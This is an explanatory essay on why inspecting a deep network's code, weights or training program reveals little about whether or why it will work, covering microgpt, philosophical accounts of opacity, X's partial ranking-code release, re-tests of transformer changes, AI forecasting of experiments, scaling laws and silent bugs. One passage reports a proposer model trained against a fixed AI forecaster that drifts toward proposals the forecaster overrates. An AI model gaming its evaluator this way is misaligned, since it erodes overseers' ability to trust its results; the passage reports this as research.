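# Why reading a deep network's code does not show whether or why it will work

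## What a deep network's code consists of

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output using a great many stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Programmers write a fairly short program that lays out the calculation, but an automatic procedure called training sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Chatbots, speech recognisers and social media ranking systems all contain deep networks. "Deep" refers to the layers of calculation between input and output, each of which works on the results of the layer before.

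Someone who has all of a deep network's files can inspect every part of it. The instructions are plain text, and one command prints every weight to the last stored digit. With most software, a reader can learn a lot from this kind of access. For example, a competent reader of a short program can often tell that it is correct and point to the lines that make it so. A reader can learn much less about whether or why a deep network works by inspecting its files.

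### A program that reading can settle

The following function, in the programming language Python, takes a list of numbers and returns the position of the second-largest.

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs[0] >= xs[1]:
        first, second = 0, 1
    else:
        first, second = 1, 0
    for i in range(2, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > xs[first]:
            first, second = i, first
        elif xs[i] > xs[second]:
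            second = i
    return second
```

Python counts positions from 0, so for the list 4, 9, 7, 2 the answer is 2, the position of the 7. The function goes through the list keeping two positions, `first` for the largest number so far and `second` for the second largest. The opening lines set both correctly for the first two numbers. If a later number is larger than the largest so far, its position goes into `first` and the old value of `first` moves to `second`. If it is larger than only the second largest, its position goes into `second`. Otherwise nothing changes. If the two positions were right before a step, they are right after it, so they are still right at the end of the list.

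That argument covers every list of two or more numbers, and it needs no tests. It also shows that a list with a single entry stops the program with an error, because `xs[1]` does not exist. If the largest number appears twice, the function returns it as the second-largest, which may or may not be what the user wanted. The reader still has to trust the Python interpreter and the processor, but there is nothing left to find out about the function itself. Researchers have trained small networks to do this task, so it is convenient for comparison.

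### The counterpart in a network

A network's counterpart to those eleven lines has four parts. The source program is the text that people write, and it defines how the network is structured, trained and run. The training data are the examples it learns from. The weights are what training produces, and they determine what the network computes. The fourth part is the run itself, on a particular machine that rounds numbers in its own way.

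Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026) reduces the source program to one file of about 200 lines of Python that runs without any added libraries. The file trains and runs a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. A GPT takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In microgpt, the pieces are single letters and the texts are people's names from a list of 32,033.

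The basic unit of the calculation is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds the products. With weights 0.5 and −1, the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1, and the inputs 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2. Many neurons then apply a function named ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron would output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The numbers computed inside the network during a run are called its activations. A layer consists of many neurons that receive the same inputs. If their weights are arranged in a table with one row per neuron, the layer's work is a matrix multiplication, which multiplies each entry in a row by the matching input and adds the products. In microgpt, a two-line function does this. Without a step like ReLU between them, two successive matrix multiplications would be equivalent to one, so extra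 layers would add nothing.

Four lines of the file set the network's structure:

```python
n_embd = 16
n_head = 4
n_layer = 1
block_size = 16
```

The network represents each letter as a list of 16 numbers (`n_embd`). It has one layer, a block of calculation that larger networks repeat many times. The block begins with attention, in which the calculation for one letter draws on the letters before it, and `n_head` splits this step into four parallel units. `block_size` is the length of the longest text the network can handle. These settings and the 27 symbols in the data (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name) determine the number of weights. A 27 × 16 table turns letters into lists of numbers, and a 16 × 16 table does the same for positions in the name. Attention uses four 16 × 16 tables. Two 64 × 16 tables follow, with a ReLU between them, and a final 27 × 16 table turns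 the result into a score for each symbol. The total is 432 + 256 + 1,024 + 2,048 + 432 = 4,192 weights.

These lines contain no facts about names. Little in the file as a whole relates to names either: only the web address of the data, a few comments, and the count of 27, which the program computes. The choice of 16 for `block_size` may also reflect the names, since the longest has 15 letters, according to *microgpt.py*, Karpathy's (2026) annotated edition of the file. Karpathy remarks that a list of cities, English words or short poems could replace the names without changes to the rest of the code. Someone who reads the code therefore learns as much about how the network will handle poems as about how it will handle names.

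Training, which starts from random weights, determines what the network does with names. The program takes one name, say "emma", and performs a forward pass, a run from input to output, at each letter. In each pass, the network assigns some probability to the letter that actually comes next. The loss, which measures how wrong the network is, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the name. It is zero if the network gave every correct letter a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probabilities approach 0. Assigning equal probability to all 27 symbols gives a loss of about 3.3, which is roughly where training begins.

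Next, the program computes each weight's gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Karpathy illustrates this with two numbers, a = 2 and b = 3, and the expression a × b + a, which equals 8. Raising a by 0.001 raises the result by about 0.004, so the gradient for a is 4. The gradient for b is 2. Moving each number slightly against its gradient lowers the result. Gradient descent repeats this step many times, adjusting all the weights at once. microgpt takes 1,000 steps, using a refinement called Adam that sets the size of each weight's step from its recent gradients.

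The run takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop. By the end the loss is around 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 9 per cent for the correct symbol, against less than 4 per cent for blind guessing. The network then generates invented names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". The line `random.seed(42)`, near the top of the file, fixes the run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the names. Changing only the 42 makes training end with different weights.

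Karpathy lists a few regularities that the weights come to capture, such as that names often start with a consonant, q and u go together, and three consonants in a row are rare. None of these appears in the file. The rule about q and u isn't written out anywhere in the weights either, since training produces only a set of probabilities that happen to agree with it. In larger models, the code is even smaller relative to the weights. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.6 billion weights, and current models have hundreds of billions, but Karpathy says the core of the source program stays the same and most of the additions serve speed and scale.

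### Whether it will work, and why

Someone who has all four parts of a network may want to know whether it will work, meaning whether its outputs will meet a stated standard on new inputs, and why it works or fails. For the hand-written function, one argument answered both questions. For microgpt, the falling loss is decent evidence that the network will do better than chance on further names, especially because each step uses a new entry from the list, so every loss the program prints is a score on an entry it has not yet trained on. But the falling loss does not help explain why the network improves.

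"Why a network works" can mean why its weights produce a particular output for a given input, or why training arrived at those weights and not others. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, note that some philosophers treat these as separate kinds of ignorance, and a person could remedy one without remedying the other.

Philosophers disagree over whether anyone can be justified in trusting a network without knowing why it works. Doboszewski and Elder think so. People come to trust instruments such as microscopes without understanding how they work, and computational reliabilism extends this reasoning to programs, holding that if a process yields trustworthy results most of the time, its users are justified in believing them. But in astronomy, Doboszewski and Elder would rely on an opaque method only where other methods provide an independent check. Duede (2022),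 in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, holds that a good score on test examples gives real support to a network's outputs, but usually less than a scientific discipline requires before it accepts a claim. Much of the dispute depends on which inputs the network will be used on. A test score is evidence of how well the network handles inputs from the same source as the test examples. For other inputs, users need a further reason to trust it, such as an account of why it works.

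The lack of such an account is usually called opacity. Paul Humphreys introduced the term into philosophy in 2004 to describe computer simulations. In a passage that Doboszewski and Elder quote, he says simulations are opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and ...". The computer takes more steps than a person can follow. Humphreys later gave a broader definition. In Duede's paraphrase, a process is opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether to accept its results. On either definition, a process is opaque to a person, and full access does not remove the opacity, which distinguishes it from secrecy. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is closed to outsiders because a company owns it, although its documentation suggests that the method is not too complex to follow.

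Creel (2020) divides transparency into three levels: the algorithm, which is the general procedure that leads from input to output; the realisation of that procedure in code; and the run, which is what happened on a given occasion, including the hardware and input data used. A program can be transparent at some levels and opaque at others. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give the example of the proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof with a program that checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month. Nobody could follow the whole run, but Appel and Haken knew the algorithm and could see it in their code, because the program did what they would have done by hand, only faster.

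Duede and Davey point out that the process of training a deep network is transparent both as an algorithm and as code, and that students in a first course often write it themselves. But nobody wrote down how the trained network gets from input to output. That procedure took shape during training, so a reader does not know the algorithm and therefore cannot see how the weights carry it out. If a network were trained to decide whether four colours suffice for a given map, Duede and Davey argue, an observer might be able to tell which map it was processing at any moment and still have no idea how it was evaluating the map.

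Duede grants that a network is fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect every weight and a computer can carry out every step, but he finds its logic "largely semantically unintelligible". He contrasts networks with ordinary linear regression, where each number in the formula has a meaning. If an analyst predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and age, for example, one number is how many pounds an extra square metre adds. The weight in row 12, column 5 of one of microgpt's middle tables multiplies an activation that is already a mixture of many others, and the result goes into a sum that later tables will mix again. The weight has no obvious translation into a statement about names, even though its value is known exactly. Duede's claim is about networks in general, and it leaves open whether somebody could, with enough work, recover the algorithm inside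 a particular network. Whether that is feasible is a matter for experiment.

### Source code without the weights

Readers seldom get all four parts outside teaching examples. A prominent case is the code that the social network X released on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes Elon Musk's promise on 10 January to publish within seven days "all code" that determines which posts X recommends to its users.

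A reader could learn a fair amount from the code X published. According to the accompanying description, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, then removes duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing words the user has muted. A transformer, the same type of network as microgpt, estimates 15 probabilities for each remaining post, including the probabilities that the user will like it, reply to it, mute its author or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed multiplier, positive for likes and reposts and negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds the results to get the post's final score. That score does not depend on which other posts the network is scoring at the same time. Reading is enough to establish these facts about the published code, as it was for the facts about the second-largest function.

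The release did not include the trained network, its training data or the values of the multipliers, which X withheld "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm". A reader could therefore see that the chance of a reply affected a post's place in the feed, but not how strongly, and could not calculate that chance for any post. An earlier release, in 2023, gave more information about the multipliers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites an analysis of that release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

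X also wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which matters more than the missing multipliers. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist whose assessment appears in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, observes that earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts. In the new design, such a preference would be in the trained weights, where no one reading the source code could see it. Wiedemann also says the network favours right-wing extremist content, because such content provokes reactions and X trained the network on reactions. That is a reasonable suspicion about the training method, but nothing in the release could confirm or refute it.

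X has since released some of the missing parts. In an update dated 15 May, it added a small trained version of the ranking network that outsiders can run (X, 2026). In August, the company published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger that includes the multipliers, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the multiplier for a reply is now 5.0, down from 13.5. Readers can use the multipliers to do the final sum, but the 15 probabilities that go into it still come from a trained network.

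Even a careful reader cannot always tell how much a partial release leaves out. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's older repository as it stood after a 2025 update, about 615,000 lines, and traced each decision back from the user's timeline to its origin. They found 13 places where running code depends on a model, list or setting that the release does not contain. For instance, all 30 ranking multipliers defaulted to 0.0, and X set the real values elsewhere. The repository also held remnants of the 2023 system that the current one does not use, so a reader who failed to check would have described mechanisms X had already abandoned. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

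X could fix most of this by publishing more, but John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, described to Engadget a problem that publishing more would not solve. As neural networks take over ranking decisions, those decisions move out of the "view or understanding of even the internal engineers", who already have the weights, the data and the machines.

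## Judging from the training program whether a network will learn

Before anyone trains a network, a reader who has only the training program may want to know whether it will produce a network that works, and whether some change to it would produce a better one. AI researchers make these judgements all the time, because they can think of more changes than they can test, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how accurate those judgements are.

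### Published improvements, tested again

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer since it was introduced in 2017. A proposal normally comes with an argument for why the new design should learn better and an experiment in which it did. To test such results, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reprogrammed more than 40 variants, trained them on the same data with nearly identical settings, and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million weights. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The exceptions were mainly small adjustments (such as a replacement for ReLU), designs that made the network larger or slower, and designs originally developed in the codebase that the study used. Because this last group did so well, Narang and colleagues suspected that a gain often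 depends on details of the implementation. They also asked the inventors of 12 of the changes whether the new code was correct, and all six who replied said it was.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (May 2026), using newer designs and networks of 1.2 billion weights. They tested 19 changes, along with the unmodified network. They trained every network on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), in the same order and with the same settings. They then ran each network through 12 standard tests of skills such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, and averaged the scores.

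Three training runs of the unmodified network with different seeds scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 per cent, averaging 48.3. The standard deviation was about 0.21 points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be luck. Six of the changes scored more than two standard deviations above the unmodified network, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between. But a researcher who tests 19 useless changes, accepting a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm each time, has a 62 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the accepted risk by the number of tests. After the correction, only two of the six improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant, along with five of the six losses.

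Softpick shows how little text can be at stake. In attention, the network gives each earlier token a score for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. For four tokens the shares might be 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Softpick, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, subtracts an equal share from each (here 0.25) and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0. In Python, the second of these lines is the whole change:

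```python
shares = softmax(scores)
shares = [max(0, s - 1/n) for s in shares]
```

Sigmoid Attention is a similarly short edit. It turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, instead of converting the scores into shares. Softpick came first among the 19 changes and Sigmoid Attention came last, 16 points below the unmodified network. Zhao's team had sorted the attention designs by whether they still relied mainly on softmax, but this did not predict which ones would succeed. They suggest that Softpick did better than Sigmoid Attention because it still lets the network concentrate on a single earlier word. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the scores.

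Next, the team trained a network of 3 billion weights with each of 12 of the changes, and an unmodified one for comparison. The table gives the effect of six of these changes on the average test score, in percentage points.

| Change | What it alters | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Removes below-average shares in attention | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Moves a step that rescales activations from before a calculation to after it | +0.67 | Training failed |
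| QK-Norm | Rescales the numbers that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | As QK-Norm, with a different function in the role of ReLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| AttnRes | Uses attention to combine the results of earlier layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid Attention | Scores each earlier token independently | −16.12 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm, one of the two clear improvements at the smaller size, broke down at the larger one. With three different seeds, its numbers grew too large for the computer to represent between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Shortly before the breakdown, its gradients looked the same size as those in the healthy unmodified network. Two other changes also failed to finish. The nine that finished all had effects in the same direction as at the smaller size, but the ranking of the improvements changed considerably, with Softpick dropping from first to sixth.

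These verdicts apply to one set of training settings, which put any change that needs its own learning rate at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues accept that different settings might rescue some of the failures, but tuning might not help. In the 2021 study, Narang's team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, and by Zhao's count 23 still did worse than the standard transformer. Zhao's code could also accommodate only a partial version of HyperConnections, one of the designs that broke down. A greater weakness is that most changes were trained only once at each size, and three runs of the unmodified network give only a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. That matters little for a loss of 16 points, but it makes HybridNorm's gain at the smaller size less certain than Softpick's, which held up over three seeds.

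A reader who believed every proposal would have predicted 19 improvements and been right about a handful. The inventors knew every line of their programs and also had experimental results.

### Asking experts and language models to predict

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked for forecasts, which neither of the previous studies did. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. The forecasters saw a detailed description of each method but not its code. For 45 pairs about language processing, the team recruited 25 researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they judged. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time.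 Counting only the best forecaster on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised this to 60 per cent. A version of the language model GPT-4.1 that the team had trained further on 6,000 older pairs and equipped with a paper search tool got 64.4 per cent.

With 45 pairs, these percentages are rough. Random guessing would get between 16 and 29 pairs right about 95 per cent of the time, and both the experts' 22 and the model's 29 fall within that range. The model's 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is better evidence. It also picked correctly in 21 of 33 cases where one idea was unpublished and other researchers had spent about 100 hours testing it. GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored about 50 per cent on the published pairs. Wen and colleagues describe this as guessing, which slightly understates the result, because a model had to choose the correct idea in both orders, and random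 guessing would do that only a quarter of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found the same benefit from studying past results. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on more than 10,000 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It then chose the better of two methods 77.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which had no such training, did so 61.1 per cent of the time.

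A description leaves out much of what a program does, so a fairer test of reading would include the code. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues ran such a test in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026). They started with a working program for each of eight past Kaggle competitions, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds in photographs and predicting taxi fares. Three language models then proposed and implemented changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look reasonable but lower it. This produced 269 usable changes with known effects. Five frontier models received the task, the complete program, its current score, the proposed change and the exact lines of code altered, and each predicted the new score.

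The main measure of success was R², the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of the changes. It is 1 if plotting the predicted effects against the actual ones gives points that all lie on a sloping straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.7), which means that about half the variation in its predictions went along with variation in the outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.38, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, reached 0.13. Predicting only whether a change will help or hurt is easier, and Opus was right 82 per cent of the time and Kimi 69 per cent.

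R² does not measure whether predictions are the right size, so a model that predicted exactly half of every effect would score a perfect 1. Bansal and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the line. For Opus it was 0.61, so its prediction for a large effect was typically about six-tenths of the actual size. They conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. Some of that is good practice, since a forecaster who is unsure ought to stay closer to zero. Dividing Opus's R² of 0.49 by 0.61 gives the slope in the other direction, about 0.8. Actual effects were therefore on average about four-fifths the size Opus predicted, so its predictions were slightly too large, if anything.

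Opus mispredicted the effect of one change that GPT-6 Astra had intended to lower the score. The program for dog breeds began with a simple classifier, and the change made a penalty on large weights ten times stronger by changing one number from 0.3 to 0.03. Opus was given the whole program and predicted a drop of 1.29 units, where one unit is the typical spread of effects on that task. The score instead rose by 1.00 unit.

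All eight tasks are small, with runs limited to 15 minutes, and some of the programs contain no deep network. One of them counts words and applies a standard statistical formula. Results also varied by task, with Opus's R² at 0.94 for detecting abusive comments but 0.39 for dog breeds. Each change had only one run, so some of the measured effects are noise that no forecaster could have predicted, and the best possible score is unknown. It is also unclear how much seeing the code helped the forecasts. When Bansal's team showed the models only a description of each change, without the altered lines, the three strongest did somewhat worse, but most of these differences were within the margin of error.

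### What past runs add to reading

The largest collection of evidence on programs that train language models comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,653 experiments that used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end processors. Most of the experiments changed how a language model was trained, for instance the model's structure or the method that sets the size of each training step, and some changed how a finished model runs. Claude Opus 5 ranked changes it had not seen by their likely benefit. Wang's team compared its ranking with the true ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Given only a description of the experiment and the change, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five sets of experiments. When it could also consult records of earlier experiments of the same kind,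 it averaged 0.77.

In one of the five sets, Wang and colleagues compared the effect of these records with the effect of more reasoning. Raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning level improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest level improved it to 0.89. They also tried 13 language models, and the worst one with the records beat the best one without them. Forecasters seem to lack mainly knowledge of what happened when people ran similar programs, which they can't get by studying the text for longer.

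Reading the program still provided information that the records lacked. One experiment applied a variant of Muon, a method for setting the size and direction of each training step, to a small language model. Switching to methods like this had usually helped other models, so a simple statistical forecast based on similar past changes predicted an improvement. But this model's program already used Muon. Opus 5, working without any records, predicted that the study's measure of loss would worsen by 0.035, and it worsened by 0.036. Looking at the program reveals this kind of overlap, which a forecaster who knows only what similar changes did elsewhere will miss.

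Records of past experiments also go out of date as designs change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol propose improvements to small language models, then tested the proposals. For GPT-type models, 52.5 per cent of its unaided proposals made the result worse, compared with 29.6 per cent when it could consult 300 past experiments. The team also trained a smaller model to make proposals, rewarding it whenever a forecaster, GPT-6 Sol with a fixed set of 100 records, predicted that they would do well. Early in training, the forecaster could pick the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37 per cent, which is worse than chance.

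The forecaster had not changed, but training had pushed the other model towards proposals that the forecaster overrated. One example was a change to a small model's optimiser that looked like a clear gain and turned out to be a clear loss. When Lin and colleagues regularly ran some of the top-rated proposals and added the results to the records, accuracy stayed above 60 per cent. Human researchers face a milder version of the same problem, because they too pick the designs that look best on paper, and those will include the ones they have overrated.

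A training program is hard to judge partly because it does not contain everything that affects its result. *MLE-World* (2026), which describes another system for forecasting experiments, lists the data, the available software libraries and the computing budget as factors alongside the code. A reader with full access could look all of these up, but would still have to work out how they interact over thousands of training steps.

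### Running the program instead

If a training run takes little enough compute, researchers can run the program instead of predicting its result. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits a 630-line program that trains a small language model. The agent makes a change, trains the model for a fixed time, and keeps the change if the score improves. It then tries another. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, which then trained 11 per cent faster.

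That is a success rate of about 3 per cent, for an agent that could read every line of the program, learn from its earlier attempts and consult the internet. The agent's judgement was probably better than this figure suggests. It could test an idea in minutes, so it had little reason to hold back doubtful ones, and each new change had to improve on a program that already included all the earlier successes. Still, if the agent could have told good changes from bad by reading the code, it could have skipped most of the 680 runs that brought no improvement.

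Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to work in the same way, testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones on larger models, although he concedes that their programs are far more complicated. The method relies on results from small models carrying over to large ones. In Zhao's study, the direction of an effect usually did carry over, but a company that had tried HybridNorm on a larger model because of its small-model results would have lost a training run.

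### Why a small change can decide the outcome

Training repeats the same calculation many thousands of times, and each repetition starts from the result of the one before, so a slight difference can build up. Suppose, for example, that there is a single weight, w, and the loss is w², which is lowest when w is zero. The gradient is 2w. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate r, each step replaces w with w − 2rw, which multiplies w by 1 − 2r. If r is 0.9, the multiplier is −0.8 and w shrinks towards zero, but if r is 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2 and w grows in magnitude without limit. Someone reading this program could work out that training converges for any learning rate between 0 and 1 and diverges for any rate above 1.

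A network has no single multiplier, because the effect of a step on one weight depends on the current values of the others, and all of them change at every step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The Boundary of Neural Network Trainability Is Fractal*, mapped the resulting boundary. He trained a very small network repeatedly with slightly different settings, such as a different learning rate for each of its two layers, and charted which combinations made training converge and which made it diverge. The line between the two regions was a fractal: enlarging any part of it revealed further twists and islands, through more than ten successive tenfold enlargements. The best-known fractal, the Mandelbrot set, also comes from repeating a simple formula and recording which settings make the numbers grow without limit.

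Bahman Torkamandi's *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) extended the experiment to GPT-style transformers, with one learning rate for attention and another for the remaining layers. The boundary was again intricate at every scale Torkamandi examined, and it surrounded a region where training converged reliably.

A training program gives the same result every time it runs with the same settings and seed, provided the machine does its arithmetic in the same way. But near the boundary between settings that succeed and settings that fail, two settings that agree to many decimal places can lead to opposite results, so a reader would have to carry out the training, or something equally laborious, to know the outcome.

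People who train networks for practical use usually choose settings well away from the boundary between training and diverging, where a slightly different learning rate changes the loss only slightly. They also take precautions. Zhao's training settings, which are typical, raise the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps and limit the size of any one gradient. A run that diverges wastes money, but it is easy to recognize as a failure.

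Engineers can't ignore the boundary, because larger steps usually train a network faster until they become too large, and because the boundary moves when the design changes. HybridNorm is an example. Zhao and colleagues attribute its failure to a known weakness of the arrangement it uses, in which activations tend to grow from layer to layer. At a given learning rate, the smaller network, with 24 layers, stayed within the limit, while the larger one, with 28 wider layers, went over it. Three seeds all failed at about the same point in training, so the larger network was probably well outside the reliable region, and not affected by the fine detail of the boundary. A specialist who knew about this weakness might have predicted trouble from the code, but would have had much the same reason to predict it at 24 layers, where training went well.

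### What theory can predict

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued, more hopefully, that the obstacle to a scientific theory of deep learning is complexity, not hidden information. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, far more than a biologist can record in a living brain. Complexity also does not always prevent prediction, since physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following a single molecule. Simon and colleagues point out that theory already predicts some of the corresponding totals and averages for networks, including how loss falls as models grow and which settings will suit a larger model.

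The relation between loss and size is called a scaling law. A well-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

```
loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28
```

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as N grows, and the third shrinks as D grows. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. For a network with 1.2 billion weights and 23 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.33 + 0.52, or about 2.54. Doubling the number of weights would lower the loss to about 2.47.

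A reader can get N from the source program, as with microgpt's 4,192 weights, and D from the data. With the formula's five constants, these two numbers give a useful forecast of how well training will go for a large language model of a familiar kind. But the constants came from hundreds of training runs, and they hold for one family of designs and one kind of text. A different design needs new runs and new constants, and a reader can't tell from the formula when a design is different enough to need them.

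Choosing settings for a larger model comes closer to pure deduction. In a wider layer each neuron's sum has more terms, so a training step at the same learning rate changes the outputs more. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) worked out how to adjust the starting weights and learning rates to each layer's width so that a step has about the same effect at any width. The best learning rate for a small network is then close to the best for a large one. They searched for good settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search took only 7 per cent as much computation as the training. The argument for these adjustments depends on the network's structure, which is specified in the source program, so in this case a careful reader can work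 out something about a network before anyone trains it.

Such results do not make learning less opaque in Humphreys's sense. Anyone who names complexity as the obstacle agrees with him that there are too many steps to follow. Simon and colleagues dispute that people must follow the steps to predict anything worth knowing, and people can evidently predict the average loss without doing so. But a scaling law cannot explain why training arrived at one set of weights and not another, because it contains no term for the weights. Two runs that differ only in their seed can finish with almost the same loss and quite different weights, and the formula predicts the same loss for both.

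Someone who uses a network cares about particular outputs, and the average can conceal a lot about those. A theory of gases also leaves out individual molecules, but someone who uses a gas usually cares about its pressure and not about any particular molecule. In Zhao's results, the loss of the network with Sigmoid Attention was only 2.4 per cent higher than that of the unmodified network, but its test scores fell by 16 points. A nearly perfect forecast of its loss could have given no hint of that fall. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published attempts to extend scaling laws from loss to performance on specific tasks, and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

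Scaling laws can therefore predict one part of whether a network will work, its average loss on text like the training data, provided that somebody has already measured smaller networks of similar design. A company that wants to build a larger version of a model it already has can estimate how much the loss will fall and what that will cost. It can't tell from the estimate whether the model will be able to do a particular job or how it will respond to a particular input. Engineers can also compare the loss with the predicted curve during training. If the loss stays well above the curve, something is probably wrong, but they can't tell from the curve whether the cause is the design, the settings or a programming error.

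## Finding mistakes that do not stop the program

Some programming errors stop a training run at once, for example when the program tries to multiply two tables of numbers with incompatible shapes. Others, which engineers call silent errors, let the program finish and return plausible results. Silent errors make the program do something its author did not intend, unlike most of the designs in Zhao's study, which worked as intended but did not help.

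### Why a faulty program can still learn

Gradient descent lowers whatever loss the program computes, even if the calculation contains a mistake. If one line scrambles some numbers, training adjusts the weights to suit the scrambled numbers. The program also does not state the correct output. Anyone can work out that the second-largest function should return the position of the 7 for the list 4, 9, 7, 2, but nobody can say in advance what a particular activation should be or what the loss should be after 1,000 steps.

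In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from their work testing training software at Amazon. The code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights, swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's weight tables. The tables were square, so their shapes still fitted and no error appeared. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed the tests for stable training.

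A smaller mistake shows how ordinary the loss curve can look. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes. It gives each class a score, softmax turns the scores into shares, and the loss, as in microgpt, is the negative logarithm of the correct one. In PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, the function `cross_entropy` applies softmax itself. A programmer who forgets this might write:

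```python
shares = softmax(network(images))
loss = cross_entropy(shares, labels)
```

Each line looks reasonable, but softmax now runs twice. The second softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1, which are too close together for it to give any class a large share. Even if the network gives the correct class a share of 1 and the others 0, the second softmax reduces the 1 to e / (e + 9), or 0.23, and the loss is 1.46. The table assumes that the other nine classes divide the remainder equally.

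| Network's share for the correct class | Loss in the correct program | Loss with softmax applied twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.46 |

Both curves start at 2.30 and fall. The correct one can approach zero, while the faulty one flattens out above 1.46. Without the correct curve for comparison, an engineer might conclude that the images were hard to classify. The network can still become accurate, because raising the correct class's score still lowers the loss, and the second softmax never changes which class has the largest share. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) examined a real program with this mistake and found that it only slowed training.

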